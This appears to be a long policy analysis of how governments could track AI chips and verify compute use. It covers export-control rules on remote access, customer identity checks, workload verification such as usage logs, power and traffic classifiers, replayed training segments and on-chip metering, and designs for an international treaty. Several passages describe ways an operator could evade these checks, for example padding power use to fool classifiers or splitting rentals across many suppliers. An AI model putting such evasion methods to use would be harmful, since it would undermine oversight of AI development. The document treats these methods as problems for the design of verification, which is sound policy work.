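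If AI development continues at its present pace, unregistered chips will matter less over time. The computing capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the largest data center would grow 16-fold in 28 months relative to a hidden cluster that stayed the same size. An agreement that stopped this growth would also stop the hidden chips from falling behind. Most of them would still work years later, and Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about three each year. A hidden stock too small to train a dangerous model when the agreement began could therefore be large enough two years later.

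## From where a chip is to what it is used for

A government that had located every AI chip would still not know what the chips were being used for. Suppose 10,000 H100s are in their authorized racks in Johor, Malaysia, and respond to every ping on time. In March, the owner rents them to a drug company that simulates molecules. In April, a developer based in Beijing takes over the contract and trains a language model on them, and in July it starts using them to answer customers' questions. The ping results stay the same throughout, and an inspector would still count 10,000 chips.

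An export officer would want to know about the new customer in April, while somebody overseeing frontier AI would care more about the change of work. Identity checks can reveal a new customer, but detecting a change of work takes workload verification, which means checking what calculations a chip or data center has performed.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that it could not buy. A cloud customer sends in data and gets results back while the chip stays where it is. BIS concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to its export rules, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

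Sales of AI chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries had required a license since November 2023. The AI Diffusion Rule moved part of this requirement into a worldwide license requirement, which BIS then declined to enforce. Exporters asked whether the older requirement still applied. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reports a concern that Chinese AI companies with operations in countries like Malaysia might have used their subsidiaries to buy Nvidia's best chips without licenses.

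The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replied on May 31 that the requirement had applied all along. But in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), BIS also told genuine data-center operators that, until further notice, it did not require them to stop using or servicing the chips they had. The guidance therefore made new purchases harder without affecting old ones. It dealt only with who received the chips, so a Malaysian-owned company could still buy them and rent them to the same Chinese developer.

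The New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips in a Johor data center on behalf of Alibaba, according to Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*.

### Whom the remote access rule covers

The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 closes much of this gap. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a license if they know that a data center will use the chips to provide a significant amount of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Foreign subsidiaries of those companies count too. BIS will consider applications case by case.

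"Significant" means a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000, and the threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s.

The threshold of 750 H100s is less than 1% of a typical frontier training cluster. At 40% of their peak speed, that many chips would need about a year to perform 10^25 operations, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. The 750-chip threshold is therefore low enough to catch any serious attempt at frontier training in one place, while letting Chinese companies rent chips for smaller projects.

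The rule also covers changes of use. If a data center bought its chips for local customers and later starts renting more than the threshold amount to Chinese companies, the owner or operator then needs a license. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to someone who had no part in the original export. Data centers that already had such customers have 90 days from the effective date, or until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to keep serving them. Those that don't will "face future export restrictions," which should matter less to a company that already has all the chips it needs than to one that wants more.

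Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier remote access significant but contestable. Data-center owners who relied on the 2009 opinion could reasonably complain if BIS punished them for it. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, so BIS must now interpret and enforce a text it did not draft.

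### What the rule leaves open

This rule applies to overseas data centers. It does not stop Chinese companies from renting chips located in the United States, because those chips have not been exported.

A customer might also stay below the threshold by splitting its work among suppliers. BIS adds up the compute at "linked data centers," meaning sites networked into a unified whole, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing one cluster between two buildings. But a developer could rent 700 H100s from each of 20 unrelated companies, 14,000 in total, and combine them over the internet with the distributed training methods described above. It is unclear whether those sites would count as linked. Each company might also know nothing about the other 19, and the license requirement depends on what the exporter or owner knows. Assembling 100,000 H100s this way would take more than 130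 suppliers, which would be hard to keep secret.

The hardest part of the rule to enforce may be its exemption for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exempts them because it thinks they don't pose the same threat to national security. A company such as Alibaba has an obvious use for recommender systems in its online shops, but it also develops large language models and can run both on the same chips, so knowing who the customer is doesn't settle whether the exemption applies. A data center would also need some idea of what its customer was computing, and BIS would need a way to check.

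The rule also depends on cooperation abroad. Malaysia has advised its data-center operators not to host, lease space to or provide services to seven companies on an American blacklist, including Megaspeed, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). This advice is weaker than a legal ban, and the people behind a listed company can easily get around it by founding a new one. But Malaysia has a reason to go further, because the United States is threatening import restrictions and new license requirements against countries that tolerate evasion.

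### Checking who the customer is

The rule requires data centers, foreign chip factories and exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. Banks already run similar checks, known as Know Your Customer (KYC). A cloud company would ask a new customer for its registration documents, the names of its ultimate owners and key staff, and what it wants the chips for. It would then compare the answers with company registers and lists of banned parties, and repeat the check when the owners changed or the customer asked for many more chips.

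In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a general duty of this kind, which would have required American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, but it had not finalized the regulation when President Trump took office. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, noted that Chinese companies were reportedly still training models on restricted chips through American and other clouds, and that the proposal could end this. The proposal would have covered chips inside the United States, which the November rule does not.

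Ansari considers identity checks technically straightforward for a single cloud company, but they work less well when a customer uses several. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim for each provider to add up a customer's chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) and issue a warning at set fractions of a regulatory limit, without looking at the customer's data or code. If the first warning came at a quarter of the limit, a customer who bought a fifth of the limit from each of five providers would reach it without triggering a warning. To catch this, the providers would have to pool their totals, which means telling a regulator, and perhaps competitors, how much each customer buys.

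Intermediaries are a more basic problem. A cloud company can identify Speedmatrix, check its directors, find nothing wrong and still not learn that the work is for Alibaba. It could forbid customers to resell capacity, or require them to name their own customers, but it would then be relying on checks made by someone else. Shell companies cause the same difficulty, especially in countries that keep owners' names secret. A cloud company also loses a sale each time it turns a customer away, so a regulator would need to audit some of its customer files directly.

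Identity checks probably stop careless evasion and make careful evasion more expensive. They also leave records that investigators can use. But they can't show what an honestly identified customer is doing, which is the main question when the customer is an American frontier developer.

### Records of chip use

The simplest form of workload verification uses records that cloud companies already keep for billing, maintenance and fraud detection. These typically include the number and type of chips, how long the customer used them, how they were connected, how much power they drew and how much data they exchanged. Ansari rates this method as deployable now.

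An overseer can use the records to work out the most computation a customer could have done. Suppose a customer used 20,000 H100s for 60 days. At peak speed, the chips could have performed just over 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in the revoked 2023 executive order. At a more realistic 40% of peak, they would have performed about 4 × 10^25. The overseer can therefore be fairly sure that the customer didn't train a model far above the threshold, but can't tell whether the chips trained one large model, trained a hundred small ones, or ran existing models to answer questions.

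Even these records are commercially sensitive. A competitor who saw a sudden rise in a developer's chip-hours could infer that a large training run had begun, and could guess from the total how ambitious the model was. But the records expose less than most of the alternatives, because they don't contain the model, data or code.

The accuracy of usage logs depends on who keeps them. A cloud company that bills by the hour has little reason to understate its customers' use, and customers will complain if it overstates it. When a developer runs its own chips, there is no bill or second party to check the log against, and the developer could delete a month of activity before handing it over. Ansari finds that the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have all relied on developers' self-reported figures, and that none has an independent technical means of verifying reported training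 compute.

A chip could make the log harder to alter by signing each entry with its secret key, as it does in attestation. H100s already have counters for operations, instructions, memory use, power and data moving between chips, and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence collects some similar readings. But Nvidia built the counters to help engineers find faults. The firmware can access them, so an owner who modified the firmware might get a genuine chip to sign false numbers.

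### Patterns in power and network traffic

An overseer who doesn't trust the owner's description of a job can look for physical signs of training. The thousands of chips in an ordinary training run work in step, so their power use and network traffic tend to rise and fall together, day and night, for weeks. Chips that answer questions work in much smaller groups and are busiest when users are awake.

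A classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, can learn to recognize these patterns. Ansari reports that classifiers developed with the MIT Supercloud Dataset, a collection of records from a university computing center, identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. They used power and network measurements for the whole cluster, along with how busy each chip's cores and memory were, and did not need access to the code or data. Detailed traffic measurements could still expose something about a developer's methods, because they contain clues about how it divides a model among its chips.

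The 95% figure comes from a setting where nobody was trying to deceive the classifier. Even there, as with location tests, most flags would be wrong if cheating were rare. If 100 of 10,000 jobs were undeclared training runs and the classifier misjudged 5% of those runs and 5% of the other jobs, only 16% of its flags would be right. The flags would still be useful for choosing which jobs to examine more closely.

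An owner trying to deceive the classifier could run pointless calculations between training steps to keep power use steady, or mix training with other work on the same chips. Ansari finds that nobody has systematically tested classifiers against such disguises, and that classifiers also do worse when a training run is split among several cloud companies. Changes in how AI is trained may also blur the pattern, even when nobody intends to deceive. In reinforcement learning, a model generates a very large number of answers and learns from the ones that score well, which makes much of the training look like ordinary use.

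Power use alone is a cruder signal, but it is harder for the owner to falsify if the electricity company has its own meter. Training BLOOM, a language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kWh a day, or an average of 150 kW. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at full load uses more than 900 times as much. The meter can therefore show that a site is using too little power for frontier training, while revealing almost nothing about what the developer is building. A high reading could also come from a climate simulation or a financial model. According to Ansari, no published study gives a false positive rate for detecting training from power use, so a regulator would not know how often it was mistaking other work for training.

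### Repeating a sample of the work

A stronger check is to repeat part of the training run a developer has described. During training, the developer regularly saves a snapshot of the model and immediately gives the overseer its hash, a short number calculated from the file that would change if anyone altered the file. The developer also keeps the code and a record of which data it used between snapshots. After the run, the overseer picks one snapshot at random, trains the model from there on the recorded data, and checks whether the result matches the next snapshot.

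A developer who had spent half the time secretly training another model would have to invent work to fill the gap. The invented segments would fail the test, because it is very hard to make up a snapshot that follows from the previous one. Repeating a segment also shows how long it should take, so the developer couldn't claim that ten days of work had occupied the chips for twenty.

The overseer needs to repeat only a small part of the run. Suppose the snapshots divide it into 10,000 segments, and 1% of them are false. By the same formula as for inspections, checking 300 random segments gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment. Repeating them would take 3% of the original run's compute. Ten times as many snapshots would cut this to 0.3% but need ten times the storage. For a model with a trillion numbers of two bytes each, storage would rise from at least 20,000 terabytes to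 at least 200,000.

Repeated calculations don't match exactly, even when the developer is honest. Chips round their results, and a large cluster may add the same numbers in a slightly different order each time, which creates small differences that can grow. The overseer has to accept enough difference to avoid accusing honest developers, but not so much that a developer could cheat undetected. Setting that limit would require tests on real frontier runs, with people trying to fool the system. There is no established error rate for runs of that size.

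The same approach works for a finished model. The overseer picks some of the recorded questions at random, puts them to the declared model and compares its answers with the recorded ones. This takes little computation, but it would let the overseer read users' private conversations unless a machine did the comparison and reported only whether the answers matched.

Repeating the training exposes far more trade secrets than any of the methods above, because it requires the model, the data and the code, which are most of what a frontier developer has to protect. One remedy is to repeat it in the developer's building, on a computer that both sides have examined, and give the inspector only a pass or fail result. Another is a cryptographic proof that the training took place as declared, which in principle reveals nothing else. In a survey of 20 mechanisms, Ansari puts such proofs among the least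 mature.

### Counting operations on the chip

On-chip metering would build a tamper-resistant counter into the processor. The chip would count its operations and sign the total, so the overseer wouldn't have to trust the owner's logs. Some versions would also stop the chip when its allowance ran out, until someone with the right key renewed it.

The cheapest of the three designs Ansari compares would adapt the counters that chips like the H100 already have, but Ansari considers it the weakest against a determined owner. James Petrie has proposed spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each with its own allowance. A block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. An owner would have to defeat many blocks, but no single protective casing would surround them.

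Petrie and colleagues have also proposed a separate processor that sits in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip and monitors every instruction and all the data going in or out. Engineers could protect one enclosure more easily than thousands of scattered blocks, and the processor could add up the work of many chips without double-counting. But an attacker who broke into it would defeat the whole system. Nobody has published how much the processor would slow the AI chip down.

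A simple count of operations discloses only how much computation the chip has done. It doesn't show whether 10^26 operations trained a model or answered questions. The enclosed processor could tell the difference because it has access to everything, but that access means its owner would need to be very confident that it reported nothing else.

Metering is much further off than the other methods. Ansari cites a review that found no working prototypes, so there is no measured error rate. Ansari also cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the technology and another four years to spread it widely enough, or five and a half to eight years in all. Chips already in use would never have the meter. Governments considering oversight in the next few years would have to rely mainly on records, patterns and repeated samples.

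### Which chips have to account for their time

All these methods check the chips that an owner presents. A developer could pass every one of them at its official data center while training a secret model somewhere else. Location data helps by giving the overseer an independent list of chips, each of which has to account for its time:

*chip-hours available − declared work − idle and repair time = unexplained chip-hours*

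Suppose a registry lists 100,000 H100s at a site in Texas, and inspections or pings confirm that they are there. Over 90 days, they provide 216 million chip-hours. The owner declares 120 million for training, 70 million for answering questions, and 10 million for idle time and repairs. The 16 million chip-hours unaccounted for are 7% of the total, but at 40% of peak speed they would be enough for about 2.3 × 10^25 operations, more than twice the European threshold. An owner might try to hide them by exaggerating the idle time. Electricity meter readings can help check this, because an idle chip uses much less power than a busy one.

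The registry also shows which chips the owner left out. If it lists 100,000 chips and the declared work covers only 92,000 serial numbers, the overseer can ask about the other 8,000 by serial number. Without the registry, the smaller declaration would look complete. Someone could also cheat by moving a chip elsewhere and still presenting its log from the approved site. This would be harder if the chip signed a ping each time it handed over a log.

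Location data can also save effort. A site with 500 chips can't do much frontier training by itself, so the overseer could require only a simple declaration there and reserve repeated calculations for the largest clusters. The November rule should help build part of the list, because American companies exempt from its license requirements must report monthly (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

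Workload verification can't make up for large gaps in the list of chips, because its logs, classifiers and repeated calculations don't cover unlisted chips. Even if owners accounted perfectly for 95% of the world's AI compute, the other 5% would be about 750,000 H100-equivalents, several times the size of a typical frontier training cluster.

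## How an international agreement would count and watch chips

Governments could limit frontier AI by agreement only if each could check that the others had declared nearly all their chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification as one party's ability to attest to what another has done, and its examples include the size and speed of the compute a country uses. No such agreement exists, but four studies describe how one might work: Scher and Thiergart's 2024 overview; *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker and colleagues; *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues; and Ansari's 2026 survey of hardware mechanisms.

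Suppose two rival countries own a million H100s between them and agree that neither will train a model above a certain size. Their officials would have to define which chips the agreement covers, collect and check declarations, watch the factories, track new chips to their destinations, inspect suspicious sites, and decide how to respond to cheating.

### Deciding which chips count

Scher and Thiergart borrow their definition of an AI chip from US export controls, which are based on total performance, performance density, and whether the maker markets the chip for data centers. This leaves out most gaming cards and ordinary CPUs. Harack and colleagues point out that the best gaming cards are nearly as capable as AI chips, so an agreement might have to cover them or make manufacturers limit their usefulness for AI. Exempting them makes the agreement much easier to run, but someone trying to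 evade it could buy them in bulk. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers or spies to notice anyone who pooled a large amount of consumer hardware, which seems right for tens of thousands of cards but less so for a few hundred.

The definition would also need regular updates, because chip designers adapt to the rules, as Nvidia did when it made slower versions of its chips for China. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists its controlled chemicals in an annex, which members can change more easily than the treaty itself. A chip agreement with a similar annex could add a new product in months.

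Negotiators would also have to set a minimum size for the groups of chips they monitor. Baker and colleagues consider only "large-scale" activity, meaning thousands of high-end chips working for several months, even if one owner spreads them over many sites. A lower limit would intrude on more people and require more precise measurements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that Aaron Scher also worked on, would require monitoring of every cluster above 16 H100s.

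### Declaring the chips that already exist

Each government would order chip owners to report how many chips they have and the type, serial number and location of each, and would pass the list to the other side or to an international body. Scher and Thiergart think a registry and physical inspections could both start within a year, given enough political will.

Inspectors would check a random sample of the declared chips, and analysts would compare the totals with sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten show how much can already be learned from public records. Epoch AI attributed to China 1.12 million of the 4.5 million chips it had not traced to a particular company. If China declared only 600,000 chips, the other side would have good reason to ask about the missing half a million. The agreement would probably also need an amnesty for people who declared smuggled chips.

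Koopmanschap and Barten argue that inspectors need to search for hidden chips only when a country joins, if they track every new chip afterwards. This makes the period before the declaration the best time to cheat, since a government could move chips to a secret site during negotiations. Scher and Thiergart therefore want governments to start tracking chips well before they need an agreement.

The draft superintelligence treaty would also require covered chips to be moved into a limited number of monitored buildings. Companies could still own the chips and use them remotely, and inspectors would have fewer places to watch. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only this one requires this. The requirement would be expensive to meet, and armed forces would resist putting their chips in buildings that foreigners inspect. Harack and colleagues suggest research into data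 centers built in shipping containers, which inspectors could examine before the military moved them to a secret location.

### Watching the factories and following new chips

Inspectors could count new chips at the factory. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could compare these companies' records. For example, if each chip needed five memory stacks, and a packaging plant received five million stacks but reported only 900,000 chips, its operator would have to explain what happened to the other 500,000 stacks. Some would be faulty, so inspectors would need to know the normal failure rate.

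TSMC would not want foreign officials studying its manufacturing methods, so inspectors could instead use portal monitoring, in which everything that enters or leaves a site passes through gates that both sides watch. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to this for missile factories in the START treaty. Scher and Thiergart propose it for data centers, where they think it could be ready in under two years. It should suit chip factories at least as well.

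Once chips left the factory, a registry would record each change of owner, and members would normally refuse to send chips to countries outside the agreement. Members would also stop production at any factory that inspectors couldn't monitor. This rule would have to cover the factories that make Huawei's chips, or China could keep adding to its stock even while TSMC's output was monitored.

A factory for frontier chips is currently too large and complex to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten expect hiding one to become easier if smaller amounts of compute, and therefore simpler chips, become dangerous. But a data center using those chips would be even easier to hide than the factory, so inspectors would lose track of the data centers first.

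### Inspecting on suspicion

Some cheating would be discovered only through a tip or a satellite photograph of an undeclared site. Six of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison therefore include challenge inspections, which let one country demand to see a particular site in another.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed challenge inspections since 1997, but no member requested one in its first 25 years. Demanding an inspection amounts to a public accusation, and finding nothing would be embarrassing. The New START nuclear treaty handled this better by allowing each side up to 18 short-notice inspections a year without accusing anyone. A chip agreement could set a similar quota and let each side use part of it at undeclared sites.

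The host country would worry that inspectors had come to spy, so it could cover screens and unrelated equipment while letting them look inside the racks for AI chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that if it refused to let them in, others could presume a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, or the agreement could make refusal itself a breach.

### Responding to a breach

The designs give much less detail on what should happen after inspectors find a violation. Scher and Thiergart leave enforcement out, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they don't say what response would deter cheating. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA also separates detection from enforcement. It looks for violations and reports them, mainly to the UN Security Council, which decides what to do. Relying on the Council would not work well for an agreement between the United States and China,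 since either could veto action against itself. The most likely penalty is that the other side would resume its own training.

The other members might also have very little time to respond if a country openly left the agreement. With a million H100s running at 40% of peak speed, that country could perform 10^26 operations in about three days. Preparing the data and software would take longer, but the country could do that before it left, so a complaints procedure that took months would be too slow.

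Some designs would make it physically difficult to start a prohibited training run. Koopmanschap and Barten would, as a last resort, cut the power to a monitored building and keep checking that it stayed off. Scher and Thiergart favor dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to everything else. The slow connections would hinder training a model across many groups, which requires repeatedly exchanging changes to the whole model, much more than answering questions in text, which requires sending only a few words.

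If the outside connection carries 100 megabits a second, sending the two terabytes of changes from the earlier trillion-number model would take about 44 hours. Even if the groups worked for nearly three hours between exchanges, the chips would be idle 94% of the time. A cheater might reduce that idle time by compressing the changes, and the limit would also slow permitted work on images and video. Still, owners could apply the limit using existing chips and specialized networking equipment, and inspectors would not need to see any code.

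### Where the four designs differ

These studies disagree more about whom inspectors would be up against than about the steps. Scher and Thiergart imagine a state prepared to spend billions of dollars on cheating. They want the checks to make violations far more difficult, for example by making a banned training run take more than 100 times as long. They also assume strong political will, comparable to the American response to the September 11 attacks but worldwide. They therefore rely heavily on physical access, because governments frightened enough to admit inspectors don't have to wait for better chips.

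Harack and colleagues deliberately choose assumptions that make their task harder: developers can split training among small sites with little loss, algorithms may improve quickly, armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and a treaty might have to regulate even that work. They therefore want a country to be able to prove that its calculations followed the rules without revealing the calculations.

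In the scheme Harack and colleagues propose, a data center publishes a cryptographic commitment to its data and code, a short string that would no longer match if anyone changed them. The inspectors and the inspected country also build a neutral data center together. The inspected country later sends its files there, and the computers check that the files match the commitment and obey the rules. The inspectors see only the result. Harack and colleagues think rules on data-center computing can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort.

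Baker and colleagues describe six independent ways to catch the same violation: security features on the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, sensors that measure power and similar signals, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each could in principle catch a violation on its own, so a government that defeated one would still face the others. The methods based on people could start soonest because they need no new technology, but they depend on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until researchers solve a long list of problems.

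Ansari rates 20 mechanisms by how close each is to working, and finds that the ones a treaty needs most are the least developed. By the time on-chip metering became widespread, more countries might be able to make advanced chips, which would make it much harder to ensure that every chip had a meter.

| | Main assumption | What existing hardware allows | What takes longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Strong political will against a state that spends billions on cheating | A registry and inspections within a year | Ping-based location: 2–4 years; secure processors fitted beside chips: about 2–3 years |
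| Baker and colleagues | Only thousands of chips working for months need checking | Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence; some devices could attach to existing chips | Reliable technical checks, which depend on further research |
| Harack and colleagues | Easily split training, fast-improving algorithms and secret military uses | Confidential computing on some leading chips | Checking rules on data-center computing: about five years |
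| Ansari | Evidence of tampering is enough; chips need not be tamper-proof | Billing records and rough power monitoring | On-chip metering: 5.5–8 years |

The clearest technical disagreement is about how far to trust existing chips. Harack and colleagues think it may be possible to quickly use the confidential computing features that some chips already have. Scher and Thiergart think those chips are probably insecure against the most capable states, and Baker and colleagues say that insecure chips may need to be replaced. Separate devices in the network or server racks avoid part of this problem, because both sides could examine them and making them doesn't require the most advanced manufacturing. Harack and colleagues think such devices could be ready after as little as several months of focused work, but say that installing them at scale raises many unanswered questions. An agreement that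 had to start soon would depend mostly on inspectors, seals and cameras, with these devices added as they became available.

### How many missing chips an agreement can bear

No inspection system would find every chip, so negotiators would have to decide how many could go missing before the agreement failed. Suppose inspectors in the two-country example account for 98% of the million H100s. The other 20,000 could secretly train a model for six months:

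*20,000 chips × 10^15 operations a second × 40% × 15.8 million seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10^26 operations*

That is 13 times the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25, and slightly above the reporting threshold in the revoked US executive order. It is much less than the leading companies can do. A typical frontier cluster of 100,000 H100s would do five times as much computation in the same six months, and Colossus 2, if it held 1.4 million H100-equivalents, would match the hidden project in under three days. A cheat could therefore not use a 2% gap to catch up with the frontier of 2026, but the gap could be far too large for an agreement with a low limit.

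The proposed limits vary by a factor of a thousand. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the draft superintelligence treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, would set the ban at 10^25. Two other proposals, Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, would set it at 10^27 and require licenses from 10^25. The number of missing chips that each limit can bear varies just as much:

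| Limit on a training run | Time 20,000 hidden H100s would need | Hidden H100s that could reach it in six months | As a share of 1 million | As a share of 15 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 35 hours | 160 | 0.016% | 0.001% |
| 10^25 | 2 weeks | 1,600 | 0.16% | 0.01% |
| 10^26 | 5 months | 16,000 | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 10^27 | 4 years | 160,000 | 16% | 1% |

The last column is based on the approximate number of H100-equivalents in the world in January 2026. As that total grows, the same number of hidden chips becomes a smaller percentage, so an agreement should state its tolerance as a number of chips. A cheater could also take longer than six months, and over two years would need only a quarter as many chips, or about 4,000 for a limit of 10^26.

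Koopmanschap and Barten roughly estimate that a million chips are untraced, far more than these tolerances allow. If all of them were as fast as an H100 and worked on one project, they could perform about 6 × 10^27 operations in six months, which is above every limit in the table. Most probably belong to ordinary companies that would declare them. But declarations would have to account for 84% of the million to keep the remaining chips from exceeding a limit of 10^27 operations in that time, and more than 98% for a limit of 10^26.

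This tolerance must also cover both missing chips and unexplained work on chips that inspectors can see. If 1% of the million chips were missing and 1% of the remaining chip-hours had no confirmed use, the cheat would again have the equivalent of nearly 20,000 chips. Baker and colleagues normally expect a cheat to exploit whichever check is weakest, but note that small violations of different kinds can add up. If separate teams checked location and use, each could report an acceptable result even though the combined total exceeded the tolerance.

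The draft superintelligence treaty's limit on further training helps explain why it would monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s. The treaty bans adding more than 10^23 operations of training to an existing model, and 16 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could reach that limit in six months. They would need about five years to reach the size at which the treaty bans new training runs.

### What better algorithms do to a fixed limit

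A limit on operations is a substitute for a limit on what AI systems can do, but as algorithms improve, the same capability takes fewer operations. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut compute needs threefold a year. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in December 2026 would take about 10^25 two years later. A developer could then obey a fixed limit of 10^26 and still train a much more capable model than the negotiators had in mind.

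The estimate dates from 2024, before AI systems did much AI research themselves. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI developer, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to help build the next generation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

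That finding is a reason to consider a faster rate, though it doesn't measure how much compute a given capability takes. If two years of algorithmic progress now happened in one, that amount would fall ninefold each year. The table shows how many hidden H100s could then train, in six months, a model as capable as one that needed 10^26 operations in December 2026.

| December | Threefold a year | Ninefold a year |
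|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| 2027 | 5,300 | 1,800 |
| 2028 | 1,800 | 200 |
| 2029 | 590 | 22 |

Even at the slower rate, the number falls below 10,000 in about five months, roughly the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to start missing data centers. At the faster rate, three ordinary servers would be enough by the end of 2029, and a limit of 16 H100s would no longer look extreme. This is also the main difference from nuclear inspection. The IAEA can use the same eight-kilogram benchmark for decades because the amount of plutonium in a bomb hardly changes, but a chip inspector's benchmark could be out of date within a year.

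Negotiators could write a falling limit into the agreement. To keep up, the limit would have to fall tenfold about every two years at the slower rate, or every year at the faster one. Each reduction would bring more companies and universities under inspection.

Domestic regulators have sometimes wanted to raise compute thresholds rather than lower them. Ansari reports a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations, because developers use more compute each year and a fixed threshold covers more and more models. This makes sense for a law about the few most capable models at any time. Scher and Thiergart note that the owners of the most compute may stay ahead even as algorithms improve, because they benefit from the better algorithms too. An agreement meant to keep anyone from reaching a particular dangerous capability can't rely on that lead, because the capability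 is still dangerous after someone else builds a stronger model.

Another option is to slow algorithmic progress. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers an agreement under which developers would submit their training code for monitored clusters, and inspectors would check it for prohibited new methods. Someone with a small secret data center would still prefer to use the large monitored clusters, which have most of the compute, but the review would make that risky. If this worked, the numbers in the table would fall more slowly. But inspectors would need to read some of the developers' most valuable secrets and recognize important new ideas, which is much harder than counting chips.

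### The speed limit and other proposals from 2026

The most prominent proposal of late 2026 relies little on counting chips. On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for US legislation, including a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI. A developer that finished a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to help build the next one. The Straits Times reports that Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait that it said it might lengthen. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Anthropic can still use a new model for safety and security work during the 14-day wait, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026).

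Verifying the speed limit depends on embedded evaluators, outsiders from groups such as METR who work inside the company with about the same access as employees. In the September essay, Amodei called embedding them the key step for checking any promise to slow down. The idea comes from banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they regulate. An evaluator could read the company's records and ask a researcher what the new model had been doing that week.

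Location data would be a poor way to check this rule. During the 14 days, the model could look for security flaws or design its successor on the same chips in the same building, and the chip count would not change. Chip records would help with the narrower question of whether the company had a second cluster that the evaluators never visited. A rival government would also have to trust the evaluators or send its own.

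Amodei doesn't propose such an exchange. In his essay, he calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build it first. He supports seeking coordination with China while keeping export controls. Parekh relays Amodei's view that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A wait of 60 to 90 days after each new model could use up much of that lead, so an American government that kept such a rule for long would probably want to know whether Chinese developers were waiting too.

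Anthropic had already proposed a US law in June that, Quartz reports, would require independent safety tests for models trained with more than 10^25 operations if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. The financial thresholds are easy to check for a company that publishes its accounts, and they exempt small developers. They would not suit a treaty, because a secret government project has no revenue and can hide its budget. The compute figure would also need checking, because regulators currently rely on what developers report.

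These are proposals for American law, and the task gets harder when other countries have to join. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* pointed out that a slowdown would require rival companies and several governments to accept the same limits at the same time, with no treaty obliging them to. The draft superintelligence treaty is meant to create that obligation, and it depends far more on chips than the speed limit does. Its inspectors would have to find nearly all of them before checking what each was doing. According to the draft itself, the United States would lose its technological lead, and sensitive information could leak.

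The two governments have so far agreed to something much more modest. The White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. A hotline needs no inspectors, but it works only if the country that had the incident decides to call.

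## Whether chip tracking helps or hinders agreement between rivals

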